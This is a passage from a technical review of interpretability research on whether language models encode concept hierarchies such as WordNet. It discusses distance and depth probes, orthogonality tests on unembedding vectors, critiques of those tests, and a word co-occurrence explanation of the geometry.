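Even distances that match the tree perfectly would not show whether the parent has its own representation. Under the average account, "mammal" is only the average of its children, for example with dog = e1, cat = e2 and mammal = (e1 + e2)/2. "Mammal" is then 0.71 from each child, and the children are 1.41 apart. Multiplying these distances by √2 gives 1 and 2, which are exactly the numbers of links in the tree.

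With three or more children, or with squared lengths, the numbers no longer match exactly, but they stay in the right order. Most studies score a distance probe by rank correlation, which depends only on the order.

Distances between siblings are even less informative. Any part that "dog" and "cat" share drops out of their difference, so their distance is the same with or without it. A shared part would increase the distance between "dog" and "car", but so would many separate properties that most animals have and most vehicles lack. In the first section, the animals that overlapped only in pairs had the same distances as animals that all shared one part.

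The bilinear score comes closer to testing the shared-part account, because in the example it measures whether the child contains everything in the parent. It is also asymmetric and gives "animal" and "mammal" the same score for "dog". But a trained W could separate parents from other words in some other way, so researchers have to check whether the trained score has these properties.

### Depth and distance in WordNet

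In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) trained distance and depth probes on BERT's hidden states for nouns and verbs. They split the probe's matrix B into a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged, and one weight for each rotated dimension. Many weights fell almost to zero during training, and the number that remained shows how many dimensions the probe used.

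The predicted depths had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the depths in WordNet, and the predicted distances had one of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The same probes reached only 0.14 and 0.22 on random trees, even on the data used for training.

The depth probe used only 19 of BERT's 1,024 dimensions. The distance probe used 263, or 92 when Limisiewicz and Mareček penalised it for using more dimensions, and with 92 the correlation was still 0.79. Only depth fits into roughly twenty dimensions, although Cao and colleagues say both do. Dropping half of the distance dimensions at random lowered the correlation by only 0.08, so the information is spread widely. When the researchers trained all their probes together on one layer, the dimensions for WordNet depth and distance overlapped heavily with each other but not at all with those for grammar.

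The experimental design partly explains the high correlations. Both words in each pair came from the same sentence, whose wording may help show how they are related. The researchers split the data by sentence, so a common word such as "dog" could appear in both the training and test sets with the same WordNet depth. WordNet's verb trees are also much shallower than its noun trees, so a depth probe can score well partly by distinguishing nouns from verbs.

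Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, used only nouns to avoid that last problem. They fitted a distance probe with 200 output dimensions to 35,352 nouns and short noun phrases, holding out 20% of every WordNet category for testing. The best correlation was 0.12 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters), 0.29 for the largest tested (1.4 billion) and 0.42 for Llama 2 7B, and Llama 2 13B did no better. The two studies differ in too many ways to say what causes the gap between 0.42 and 0.80, but 0.42 is probably the better estimate of how well a linear map recovers WordNet distances for nouns in general.

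Some of that 0.42 may come from the words' form rather than their meaning. For example, "hunting dog" contains "dog" and is close to it in WordNet. Orhan and colleagues ran the same test on speech models, using recordings of the nouns. A model trained only on French speech still reached 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the best model trained on English. A text model could similarly use overlap in spelling.

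A probe with only two output dimensions put the large groups of mammals in sensible places but missed the individual links between words. Orhan and colleagues also question path length as a target, since there is little reason for a model to represent the distance from "dog" to "river" as precisely as the distance from "dog" to "cat". They trained a second probe that only had to place linked words closer together than unlinked ones, and it was better at ranking a word's neighbours. They split the data by word, and the training set has members of every category, so the split doesn't test whether the geometry extends to a new branch.

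### Rebuilding a tree of 46 concepts

A correlation over thousands of pairs can be fairly high even if the probe places only the broad categories correctly. Rebuilding the tree link by link is harder. In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) tried this with nine models, from word2vec to BERT and GPT-2.

They first trained a small neural network to predict whether one concept is above another in WordNet, at any distance. No concept appeared in both the training and test sets. To discourage lexical memorisation, they had each concept appear, where possible, about equally often as the parent and as the child. F1 scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, and a network trained on random vectors did no better than guessing.

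They then ran the network on every ordered pair from 46 new concepts and used its confidence to estimate how close each concept was to each possible parent. An algorithm selected the tree that linked all the concepts most closely, with one parent for each concept except the root. Each tree's score was the number of edits needed to turn it into the original WordNet tree. BERT's tree needed 49 edits, GPT-2's 55 and word2vec's 59, all more than one per concept. The rebuilt trees had the main categories but got many of the finer relations wrong.

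A classifier that scores well on pairs of concepts can still produce a poor tree because there are so many pairs. Forty-six concepts make 2,070 ordered pairs, and few of these are real parent-child relations, so even a modest error rate produces many false links. The classifier was also less accurate for more specific concepts in most models. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that general concepts are easier to classify because they occur more often and in more varied contexts.

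They report that linear probes could not recover WordNet's structure, and conclude that models represent it nonlinearly. Given the later correlations, that conclusion is too strong, at least for approximate distances. The probes' failure is still compatible with those correlations, because a linear map with a correlation of 0.4 could get most of the individual links wrong.

### Direction and transitivity

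If "dog" is below "mammal" and "mammal" is below "animal", then "dog" is below "animal" and not above it. A model that represents a hierarchy should represent both facts. Earlier tests for such implied relations were often too easy. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT by Lin and Ng (2022), in which a probe that recognised two connected links also recognised the relation they imply about 80% of the time. But the probe's training data included indirect relations as well as direct ones.

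Cao and colleagues trained their bilinear probe only on direct relations, and never on both a pair and its reverse. They used about 2.7 million pairs of word occurrences, and tested transitivity on another 6.9 million indirect pairs. These numbers overstate the variety of the data, because the direct pairs in which the second word is the parent cover only 3,571 pairs of WordNet senses, repeated across many sentences.

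They compared three kinds of language model with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. The causal model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads from left to right. The masked model, ModernBERT, predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. The diffusion model, LLaDA 8B, does this too, but generates text by filling in hidden words over several rounds. Each score below is the margin over a probe trained on random vectors.

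| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a parent | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Recognising a child | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Parent, right in both orders | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Child, right in both orders | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Indirect parent | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Indirect child | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.16 |

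Parents and children are only partly separable from other words, even in Llama. Part-of relations gave similar margins, with 0.27 for recognising the whole from a part and 0.21 for the reverse. Their margins for direction were much lower, at 0.07 both ways.

A pair counts as right in both orders only if the probe labels "dog, mammal" as child and parent and "mammal, dog" as parent and child. For Llama, 25% of pairs met this standard before subtracting the random baseline. The measure does not isolate direction, because a pair also fails if the probe calls it unrelated in either order. But other evidence also points to a weakness with direction. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained linear probes on sentences such as "The word animal relates to dog" and then reversed the words and the label. It concludes that Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 favour hypernymy over hyponymy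 and do not represent direction in a balanced way.

Transitivity weakens with distance. Llama's margin stayed above 0.10 for pairs two to six links apart and fell below zero at nine. In the six-word example, containment works equally well at any distance, so this decline is evidence against a clean version of containment. But the decline may come partly from the probe, which was trained only on direct relations and pairs that were mostly far apart. It could have learned to treat any distant word as unrelated, regardless of what the model represents.

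The models' ranking is not a fair comparison of causal, masked and diffusion training. ModernBERT has 395 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the other two language models, but beat LLaDA on all six tests. Cao and colleagues also took the main results from each model's last layer, which may suit some models better than others.

The models differed in where the information came from. Cao and colleagues hid the word in some runs, and in others changed the attention mechanism so that the hidden state no longer reflected the right context. For recognising a parent, hiding the word reduced Llama's margin by 0.17 on average, while removing the context reduced it by 0.06. In ModernBERT and LLaDA, the context mattered slightly more than the word. For indirect parents in Llama, hiding the word reduced the margin by 0.24, while removing the context raised it by 0.07. Llama's representation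 of a noun's more distant parents thus seems to depend mainly on the noun and little on the sentence.

### Trees that exist only in the prompt

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, applied distance and depth probes to trees that the model had never seen. Each prompt contained a small binary tree whose nodes were labelled with random numbers. The model had to write out the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a third. This tests how a model reasons about a hierarchy in its prompt, but does not directly test how it represents stored concepts such as "animal", whose place in a hierarchy it must have learned in training.

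The main trees had one or two levels below the root. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen solved 88.5% of the problems. The researchers took its hidden states at the node labels in the final answer and reduced them to ten principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. They then fitted a linear map B so that ‖B(x − y)‖ approximated the tree distance between two nodes with reduced states x and y, and fitted a linear direction to depth.

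To test whether the model used the information the probes detected, the researchers removed six dimensions (five for distance and one for depth) from one layer as the model ran. Accuracy fell sharply on problems the model had originally solved. It fell about as much when they instead removed the top six principal components of the model's states over its whole chain of reasoning. The probe's directions come from ten components that account for about 90% of the variance, so much of the drop in accuracy may come from removing high-variance directions, whether or not they encode the tree.

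The distance probe transferred well to trees with three or four levels. The depth probe transferred poorly, with a correlation of about 0.2–0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance depends only on how two nodes relate, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root. However, the depth probe was already weak on the original trees, with a correlation of 0.37 at its best layer.

A simpler explanation for the strong distance result is that the probe reads each label's position in the answer. The number of links between two nodes on a shortest path equals how many places apart they are in the written list. A probe could therefore use position to get the right distance for every correctly answered one-step problem, in a tree of any size. It would do worse when the model wrote a wrong path, which is what Dawes and colleagues found. Their control, shuffling the nodes, doesn't rule this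 out because it also breaks the relationship between position and distance. Position would not reveal depth in the same way.

Their results on other tasks fit this explanation. On HiBench questions about leaves and common ancestors in a tree, the correlation was 0.91 for depth and 0.37 for distance. The same reasoning model's correlations were 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance on the steps of solutions to school maths problems, where another language model judged which steps depended on which. Distance seems to have an advantage over depth only when the task is to write out paths.

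## Testing whether a child is its parent plus an orthogonal part

Researchers who train distance and depth probes fit a matrix until a model's vectors match a tree. Park and colleagues instead started from the requirement that adding a vector for "animal" to a model's state should make animal words more likely and change nothing else. They proved that a child's vector must then equal its parent's vector plus a part at right angles to the parent's. This makes the shared-part account precise and predicts angles that researchers can measure.

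For these tests, Park and colleagues used only the model's fixed unembedding vectors, without passing any text through the model or measuring its intermediate layers. A positive result would describe how "dog" and "cat" are related as possible outputs, not what the model computes when they appear in its input.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

Rescaling a model's vectors can change the angles between them, as Yao, Li and Liu point out, so a claim about right angles needs a reason for preferring one scale. A model's probabilities depend only on the products λ(x)·γ(y) of final hidden states and unembedding vectors. A researcher can therefore subtract a constant vector γ₀ from every unembedding vector, apply any invertible matrix A, and compensate in the hidden states:

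g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀), ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x).

Every probability stays the same, because A cancels out and subtracting γ₀ changes every token's score by the same amount. But the angles between concepts change. Park and colleagues choose A so that concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes, are orthogonal. They call an inner product with this property a *causal inner product*.

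They estimate it by *whitening* the vocabulary:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the average unembedding vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance. After whitening, the vocabulary varies by the same amount in every direction. The results depend heavily on this step. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, the predicted right angles disappeared. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), which builds a feature-finding network on this geometry, likewise got no meaningful features from unwhitened unembedding vectors.

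### From steering one concept to right angles

Adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). A vector for "animal" should raise the odds of animals against everything else. It should not favour dogs over cats, because then it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog". The product v·g(y) must therefore be the same for every animal token, with a single lower value for every non-animal token. A suitable choice of γ₀ makes that lower value zero.

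This also gives the vector a natural length. A steering vector of any length raises the odds of animals, but Park and colleagues fix the length so that an animal token's inner product with the vector equals the vector's squared length. Dividing by that squared length gives a score of 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else. Fixing the lengths makes it meaningful to subtract one concept's vector from another's, and the theorem states four relations between such differences.

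| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| A parent is orthogonal to the difference between its child and itself | animal ⟂ mammal − animal |
| A parent is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children | animal ⟂ bird − mammal |
| The difference between two parents is orthogonal to the difference between two children of one of them | animal − plant ⟂ bird − mammal |
| One step down the tree is orthogonal to the next | animal − organism ⟂ mammal − animal |

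Park and colleagues prove that "animal" is orthogonal to mammal − animal by treating this difference as the contrast between mammals and other animals. Steering towards "animal" should not change that contrast, which under the causal inner product means that the two vectors are orthogonal. By the same argument, "animal" is orthogonal to bird − animal, and subtracting the mammal result from this one shows that "animal" is also orthogonal to bird − mammal.

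The relation between successive steps also follows by algebra. Write o, a and m for "organism", "animal" and "mammal". Orthogonality between each ancestor and the differences below it gives a·m = a·a and o·m = o·a, so

(a − o)·(m − a) = a·m − a·a − o·m + o·a = 0.

The relation involving plants needs one more premise, that steering towards "plant" doesn't change the odds of birds against mammals.

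All of this assumes vectors that steer one concept perfectly, which Park and colleagues do not expect training to produce exactly. They expect each animal's product to scatter around the common value, with a spread much smaller than the gap between animals and non-animals.

### Tests on more than 900 WordNet concepts

For each WordNet entry, Park and colleagues collected the tokens in Gemma 2B's vocabulary that belong to it or to anything below it. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept only entries with at least 50 tokens. That left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

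The average of a category's whitened vectors would be a simple estimate of its concept vector, but individual words' scores on it varied widely. Park and colleagues instead used a form of linear discriminant analysis:

u = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖, v = (u·m)u.

Here m is the average of the category's word vectors and C is their covariance. Multiplying by C⁻¹ (in practice, a pseudo-inverse) gives less weight to directions in which the category's words differ a lot. The factor u·m sets the length to the words' average projection onto u.

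They first checked whether the vectors work on new words by fitting each one to 70% of a category's words and scoring the rest. For most concepts, the held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also scored near 0. The words in a category therefore have something in common that isn't limited to the words used for fitting. But the collections contain several forms of each word, so "dog" may have been in the training part and "Dogs" in the test part, which would make the test easier than recognising a new animal.

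They then calculated how steering along a contrast between two parents would change the log-odds of pairs of words. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of this change across all the pairs.

| Direction added | Change between the parents' words | Contrast between children | Change between the children's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
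| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages match the theory's predictions, but the standard deviations are less encouraging. After whitening, tokens' projections on any direction of length 1 have a standard deviation of 1, so the change for two randomly chosen tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The direction from "plant" to "animal" shifts the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile almost as much as an arbitrary direction would, typically by a factor of about three. It favors neither group on average, but under the theorem the odds should not change for any pair. The test also adds little independent evidence, because the changes follow from the same unembedding vectors used to estimate the directions.

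Park and colleagues tested orthogonality by measuring the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. They compared the results with two controls, one using a random concept as the parent and the other using shuffled unembedding vectors.

| Version | All words | Separate 70% samples for parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| True parent | Near 0 | Near 0 |
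| Random parent | Well below 0 | Well below 0 |
| True parent, shuffled vectors | Near 0 | Clearly negative |

The results for verbs and for LLaMA-3 8B were similar. The shuffled control gives right angles when all words are included, even though its categories are arbitrary collections of vectors. This casts doubt on the random-parent control's apparent evidence that right angles are special to real hierarchies.

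### Emotions, nonsense categories and untrained matrices

The controls in that table answer an objection to the first version of the paper. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the right angles are trivial in spaces with many dimensions. They ran Park and colleagues' code on a set of emotions and on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". They also ran it on animal categories with an untrained unembedding matrix. All three showed much the same pattern as the animals in the trained model. "Joy" was nearly orthogonal to "sadness", although they are opposites.

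Whitening is part of the explanation because it spreads the vectors as evenly as possible. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, it can make all the token vectors orthogonal to each other. Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't do that completely. But two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a cosine of only about 0.02 in absolute value, so most unrelated vectors will look orthogonal anyway.

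Park and colleagues also represent a set of sibling concepts by the shape with those concepts at its corners, such as a triangle for "mammal", "bird" and "fish". Golechha and colleagues found the same shapes for nonsense categories, which is unsurprising because any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle.

A model with six tokens shows how an invented category can satisfy the theorem. Let the whitened vectors a, b, c, d, e and f be orthonormal, and invent a category that contains a, b and c. Its vector must be

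p = (a + b + c)/3,

because each member's product with p is then 1/3, which is also the squared length of p. Now treat a single token as the supposed child.

| Supposed child | (child − p)·p | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| a, inside the category | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 | 0 |
| d, outside the category | 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 | −0.5 |

Golechha and colleagues give this example without dividing by 3. With a + b + c as the parent, the product for a is 1 − 3 = −2 rather than 0, so the example as printed fails the orthogonality test. With the division, it supports their objection, because the members of a meaningless category pass the test.

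The random-parent control can look convincing even for a made-up category. In the row for d, the mismatched parent gives −0.5, while the matched parent gives 0. Lee and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. If a child x and a random parent y are unrelated, x·y is close to 0, so (x − y)·y is close to −‖y‖², which can't be zero. When x and y have equal lengths, the cosine between x − y and y is about −0.71, whatever the model has learned.

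Orthogonality also fails to separate the shared-part account from the average account. Take two children x and y of equal length and define the parent as their average, p = (x + y)/2. Then

(x − p)·p = (‖x‖² − ‖y‖²)/4 = 0,

whatever the angle between x and y. A right angle between "animal" and dog − animal is therefore no evidence by itself that the model has a part for "animal" separate from its animals.

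### The reply and the split-sample control

In a comment on *The geometry of feelings and nonsense*, an earlier post that used the same word lists, one of the paper's authors accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and that nested sets of words produce right angles even after shuffling. The author also pointed out that the post plotted "joy" in the plane of "sadness" and "emotion" without estimating a vector for "joy". In separate emails, the paper's authors argued that a context can make both sad and joyful words more likely, so the two concepts need not point in opposite directions. This is consistent with their theory, but it limits how far the geometry captures ordinary opposites.

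Park and colleagues' main answer is a control in which they independently drew 70% of each concept's words, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The right angles remained for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones. The team also describes a cosine of −0.2 as "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions.

Unrelated words should give a value of roughly that size. Suppose all the word vectors are orthogonal and have equal length, each concept vector is a plain average, and the child has half of the parent's N words. The parent's squared length is then 1/(0.7N), about 1.43/N, but its dot product with the child is 1/N. Because these two values differ, the cosine is −0.24, or −0.16 if the child has a quarter of the parent's words. When the word vectors have a large common part, that part dominates both averages and the cosine stays near 0.

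The control therefore rules out categories whose words have nothing in common, as the scores on held-out words already did. But it doesn't show that the words share a single part, because animal words that overlap only in pairs would pass every test of this kind. Nava and Wyart also reproduce the result, including the separate samples, from word co-occurrence alone.

On average, 70% of the child's sampled words still appear in the parent's sample. A stricter test would estimate "animal" without any mammals and then test it against "mammal", like holding out a whole branch when training a probe.

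One reader of the post built categories from random tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. These categories formed the same shapes as the animal categories, but with corners closer to the centre. That makes sense if averaging largely cancels out unrelated words but preserves what related words share. The length of a concept vector may therefore be more informative than its angles.

### Orthogonality in hidden states

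Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers an open question. Two later studies ran the orthogonality test on hidden states and got opposite results.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 19 language models and 25 vision models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They whitened each model's hidden states and represented each concept by the average over its members. The cosine between a parent and the difference between child and parent was about 0 at every layer, while the cosine between parent and child averaged 0.72. When they replaced the parent with a random concept, the first cosine was −0.71, the value for unrelated vectors of equal length.

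If a parent's members include its children's, averaging could produce much of this orthogonality. The differences between the children and their average, weighted by number of members, sum to zero, so the dot products of these differences with the parent also average zero, at any layer and in any model.

The results for siblings fit the explanation that a parent vector is just the average of its children's vectors. The differences from a parent to two of its children had an average cosine of −0.30. In the simplest account where siblings share a part, their remaining parts are orthogonal to each other, so the cosine should be 0. If the parent is instead the average of k evenly spaced children, the cosine is −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four children. The study is good evidence that related concepts have similar hidden states throughout a model, but its parent vectors may be only averages.

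*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) avoided this overlap by using separate texts for each concept. The concepts were mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, whose definitions determine which are kinds of others. A language model wrote short texts about each one, and Gangloff took the hidden state at the last token of each text. Park and colleagues' estimator gave cosines of −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents, compared with −0.70 for random ones. If parent and child vectors have equal lengths, these figures imply a cosine between them of only 0.08–0.10, compared with 0.02 for random pairs, so the child's vector contains very little of the parent's.

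Simpler vectors, built from average hidden states, reflected how close two structures are in the hierarchy, but they did not show which was more general across 520 pairs of a structure and one of its ancestors. A text about a structure scored no higher on that structure's ancestors than on unrelated structures at the same distance. Word statistics from the texts gave the same result.

The models did represent membership in another form. Gangloff trained a linear probe on true and false statements of the form "x is a c", leaving out the structure to be tested. The hard cases were false statements about an object that belongs to the parent but not to the child, such as calling a non-abelian group abelian. The probe separated these from true statements with an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. That the concept vectors failed is therefore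 not evidence that the models lack the hierarchy. They may have failed because they were made by averaging whole texts and reading them at the last token, which may carry little information about a mathematical text's subject.

Orthogonality appeared in the studies where a parent's examples could include its children's, but not in those where parent and child had separate texts. This overlap may not be the only reason the results disagree, because the studies also differ in models, subject matter and method.

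### Concepts as regions bounded by attributes

Xiong's lattice representation hypothesis is the nested-regions account, in which attributes set the boundaries of each concept's region. It doesn't require a vector for "animal". A *lattice* is an ordering in which any two concepts have a closest common generalisation and a broadest common specialisation.

Xiong starts with a vector for each WordNet concept, averaging the model's last-layer hidden states over the tokens of its name and then over its synonyms. For each attribute, such as "has fur", the direction is

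d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of concepts with and without the attribute, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are their covariances. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The threshold lies halfway between the two groups' average projections on d.

To test whether concept A falls under concept B, Xiong lists each concept's projections on all the attribute directions and scales each list to length 1. The inclusion score is a weighted average of how well A satisfies the attributes, with the most weight on those that are strongest in B:

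Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(B_m) σ(A_m) / Σ φ(B_m),

where the sums run over attributes m, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ).

Suppose the only attributes are "breathes" and "barks", with animal = (1, 0) and dog = (0.71, 0.71). "Dog" scores 0.67 as a member of "animal", and "animal" scores 0.62 as a member of "dog". Unlike a distance, the score depends on the order of the two concepts, and here it is correctly higher for "dog" in "animal". But the margin is small, and "animal" scores only 0.65 as a member of itself. The score is a graded measure of compatibility, which is a much looser relation than one region lying inside another.

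The table gives F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B on both tasks, recognising a concept's attributes and deciding which concept falls under which.

| Task and method | Animals | Plants | Food | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, fitted directions | 82.5 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 75.0 |
| Attributes, averages | 63.7 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 68.4 |
| Inclusion, fitted directions | 77.1 | 70.4 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
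| Inclusion, averages | 66.7 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 56.8 |

Fitted directions do better than averages throughout this table. Xiong reports the same for every model and domain, but the results for plants in Mistral 7B are an exception, where the region method scored 57.1 on inclusion and the averages 60.5. Larger Llama models did slightly better on physical concepts and much better on abstract ones.

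Some of the inclusion score may come from names. The synonyms for "German shepherd" include "German shepherd dog" and "German police dog", so the averaged vector contains hidden states for the word "dog". A baseline that uses only the names would show how much this raises the score.

Xiong also combined pairs of concepts. The closest generalisations of "dog" and "wolf" sensibly included "predator", "animal" and "canine". The common specialisations are harder to defend. For "horse" and "zebra" the method returned "horse", "pony" and "stallion", although nothing is both a horse and a zebra. These lists look more like nearby words than the results of set operations.

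The region account and the shared-part account also overlap. In Park and colleagues' theory, every animal scores 1 on the animal vector and everything else scores 0, so a threshold at 0.5 defines a region that contains only the animals. Adding a threshold for "mammal" produces a smaller region inside it. Nested regions can therefore exist whether or not the model has a separate part for "animal". Atypical members such as "sponge" would be a better test, but Xiong's averages over whole domains do not show how such members score.

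## How far word co-occurrence and training explain the hierarchy

The right angles between parent and child vectors could come from the training text alone. Nava and Wyart note that people write "bird" near "animal" more often than near "flower", so a model that learns from such patterns will give "bird" and "animal" similar vectors. They argue that the rest of the hierarchical geometry follows from this.

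### From word counts to a tree

Nava and Wyart took English Wikipedia, deleted every word that WordNet does not list as a noun, and counted how often two words came within 16 places of each other, with more weight on closer pairs. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of these pairs made up of words i and j, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the two words' overall shares. Chance alone would give PᵢPⱼ. Their measure of association is

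Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is 0 at chance and never exceeds 2. It matters because word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, in effect chooses vectors whose inner products approximate a matrix much like M.

On average, M falls with the number of links d between two words in WordNet, roughly as f(d) = 1.967·exp(−1.235d). By this formula, words one link apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, words two links apart 1.2 times, and words four links apart 1.01 times.

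The theory assumes that M depends only on distance in the tree, apart from noise, and that f is positive and gets smaller with every extra link. The proofs also require a regular tree, in which all words on the same level have the same number of children. WordNet's branches are uneven, so Nava and Wyart ran their tests on regular trees cut from it.

Both theorems are about the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector assigns each word a score such that multiplying the scores by M rescales them all by the same factor, the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the main directions of the word vectors.

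According to the first theorem, one can always choose eigenvectors of two kinds. A depth pattern gives the same score to all words at the same level of the tree. A split pattern belongs to one branching point, gives opposite scores to the branches below it, and gives every other word zero. The theorem follows from symmetry, because swapping two sibling branches changes no distances in the tree.

The second theorem orders these patterns by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth pattern whose scores all have the same sign. Among the splits, the leading eigenvalue for a taller branch is at least as large as the one for a shorter branch, so the split between plants and animals comes before the split between birds and fish.

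### The organism tree worked through

Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". The fitted curve gives

f(0) = 1.967, f(1) = 0.572, f(2) = 0.166, f(3) = 0.048, f(4) = 0.014.

For the split between plants and animals, give "plant" the score x, "flower" and "tree" the score y, their counterparts on the animal side −x and −y, and "organism" 0. Multiplying by M replaces each word's score with a sum over all seven words, each weighted by f of its distance:

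plant: [f(0) − f(2)]x + 2[f(1) − f(3)]y = 1.801x + 1.047y

flower: [f(1) − f(3)]x + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)]y = 0.524x + 2.105y.

These scores form an eigenvector if the results equal λx and λy, which requires

λ² − 3.906λ + 3.242 = 0,

so λ is 2.71 or 1.20. To check the larger value, set x = 1 and y = 0.867. "Plant" becomes 1.801 + 0.908 = 2.709, and "flower" becomes 0.524 + 1.825 = 2.349, which is 2.709 times 0.867.

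The finer splits are easier to work out. If "flower" is assigned 1, "tree" −1 and every other word 0, multiplying by the matrix changes the value for "flower" to f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 and the value for "tree" to −1.80. The other words stay at 0 because each is equally far from "flower" and "tree". The split between "bird" and "fish" works the same way. The remaining three eigenvalues belong to depth patterns.

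| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Depth, all scores with the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Depth, second pattern | 1.73 |
| Plants against animals, second pattern | 1.20 |
| Depth, third pattern | 1.06 |

The seven values add up to 13.77, as they must, because the sum of M's diagonal is 7 × 1.967. The broad split is stronger than the finer ones because six words contribute to it rather than two. The finer splits are only slightly stronger than the second depth pattern, so a little noise in real data could mix them.

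### Tests on word2vec and Gemma 2B

Because of this mixing, Nava and Wyart compare groups of eigenvectors instead of single ones. Their alignment measure is

g(k) = (1/k)‖UᵀV‖²,

where U holds the top k eigenvectors of the real vectors' inner products, V holds the top k that the theory predicts, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The measure is 1 if the two groups span the same space. For random directions in a tree of 15 words, it averages k/15.

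The researchers sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of 21 root concepts. As a baseline, they shuffled which vector belonged to which word across the whole vocabulary. For a stricter baseline, they shuffled the vectors only within each tree, to test whether each vector was in the right position. Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's whitened unembedding vectors aligned with the theory better than either baseline. The researchers could build seven-word trees under 144 roots, and the result held for most of those roots.

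The Gemma result is more informative than the word2vec result. Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of training the model, so that test mainly checks whether word counts in individual trees follow the average curve. Gemma learned its vectors by predicting text, and nothing in the procedure forced them to match.

They also built vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' estimator to them. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was again close to zero for true parents and far from zero for random ones, though the values were more spread out than in Gemma.

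In the organism tree, two fitted numbers and some averaging are enough to produce a near-right angle. If the vector for the concept "animal" is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", its cosine with the difference between "bird" and that average is −0.04. With the plant average as a mismatched parent, the cosine is −0.56.

In a tree this small, though, the right angle depends on including "bird" in the average for its parent category. If the average includes only "animal" and "fish", the cosine drops to −0.51. Each word affects the average less in larger categories, but the calculation suggests that averaging contributes to the effect alongside the word counts.

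### A statistical origin and a working mechanism

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "need not" reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy, and the evidence supports this. If word counts alone produce right angles, finding right angles is not evidence of anything beyond those counts.

They go beyond their evidence when they write that this organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their tests show where the organisation could have come from, but not how the model uses it. Gemma computes every output from its unembedding vectors, so their organisation affects its predictions whatever its origin. Sakata and colleagues changed models' answers by editing hidden states along parent directions, and those edits would work just as well if the directions came from word counts. People also write about birds and animals together partly because birds are animals, so a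 model could learn a genuine is-a mechanism from these statistics. To show that a model has no such mechanism, someone would have to intervene on it and find that nothing in it behaves like one.

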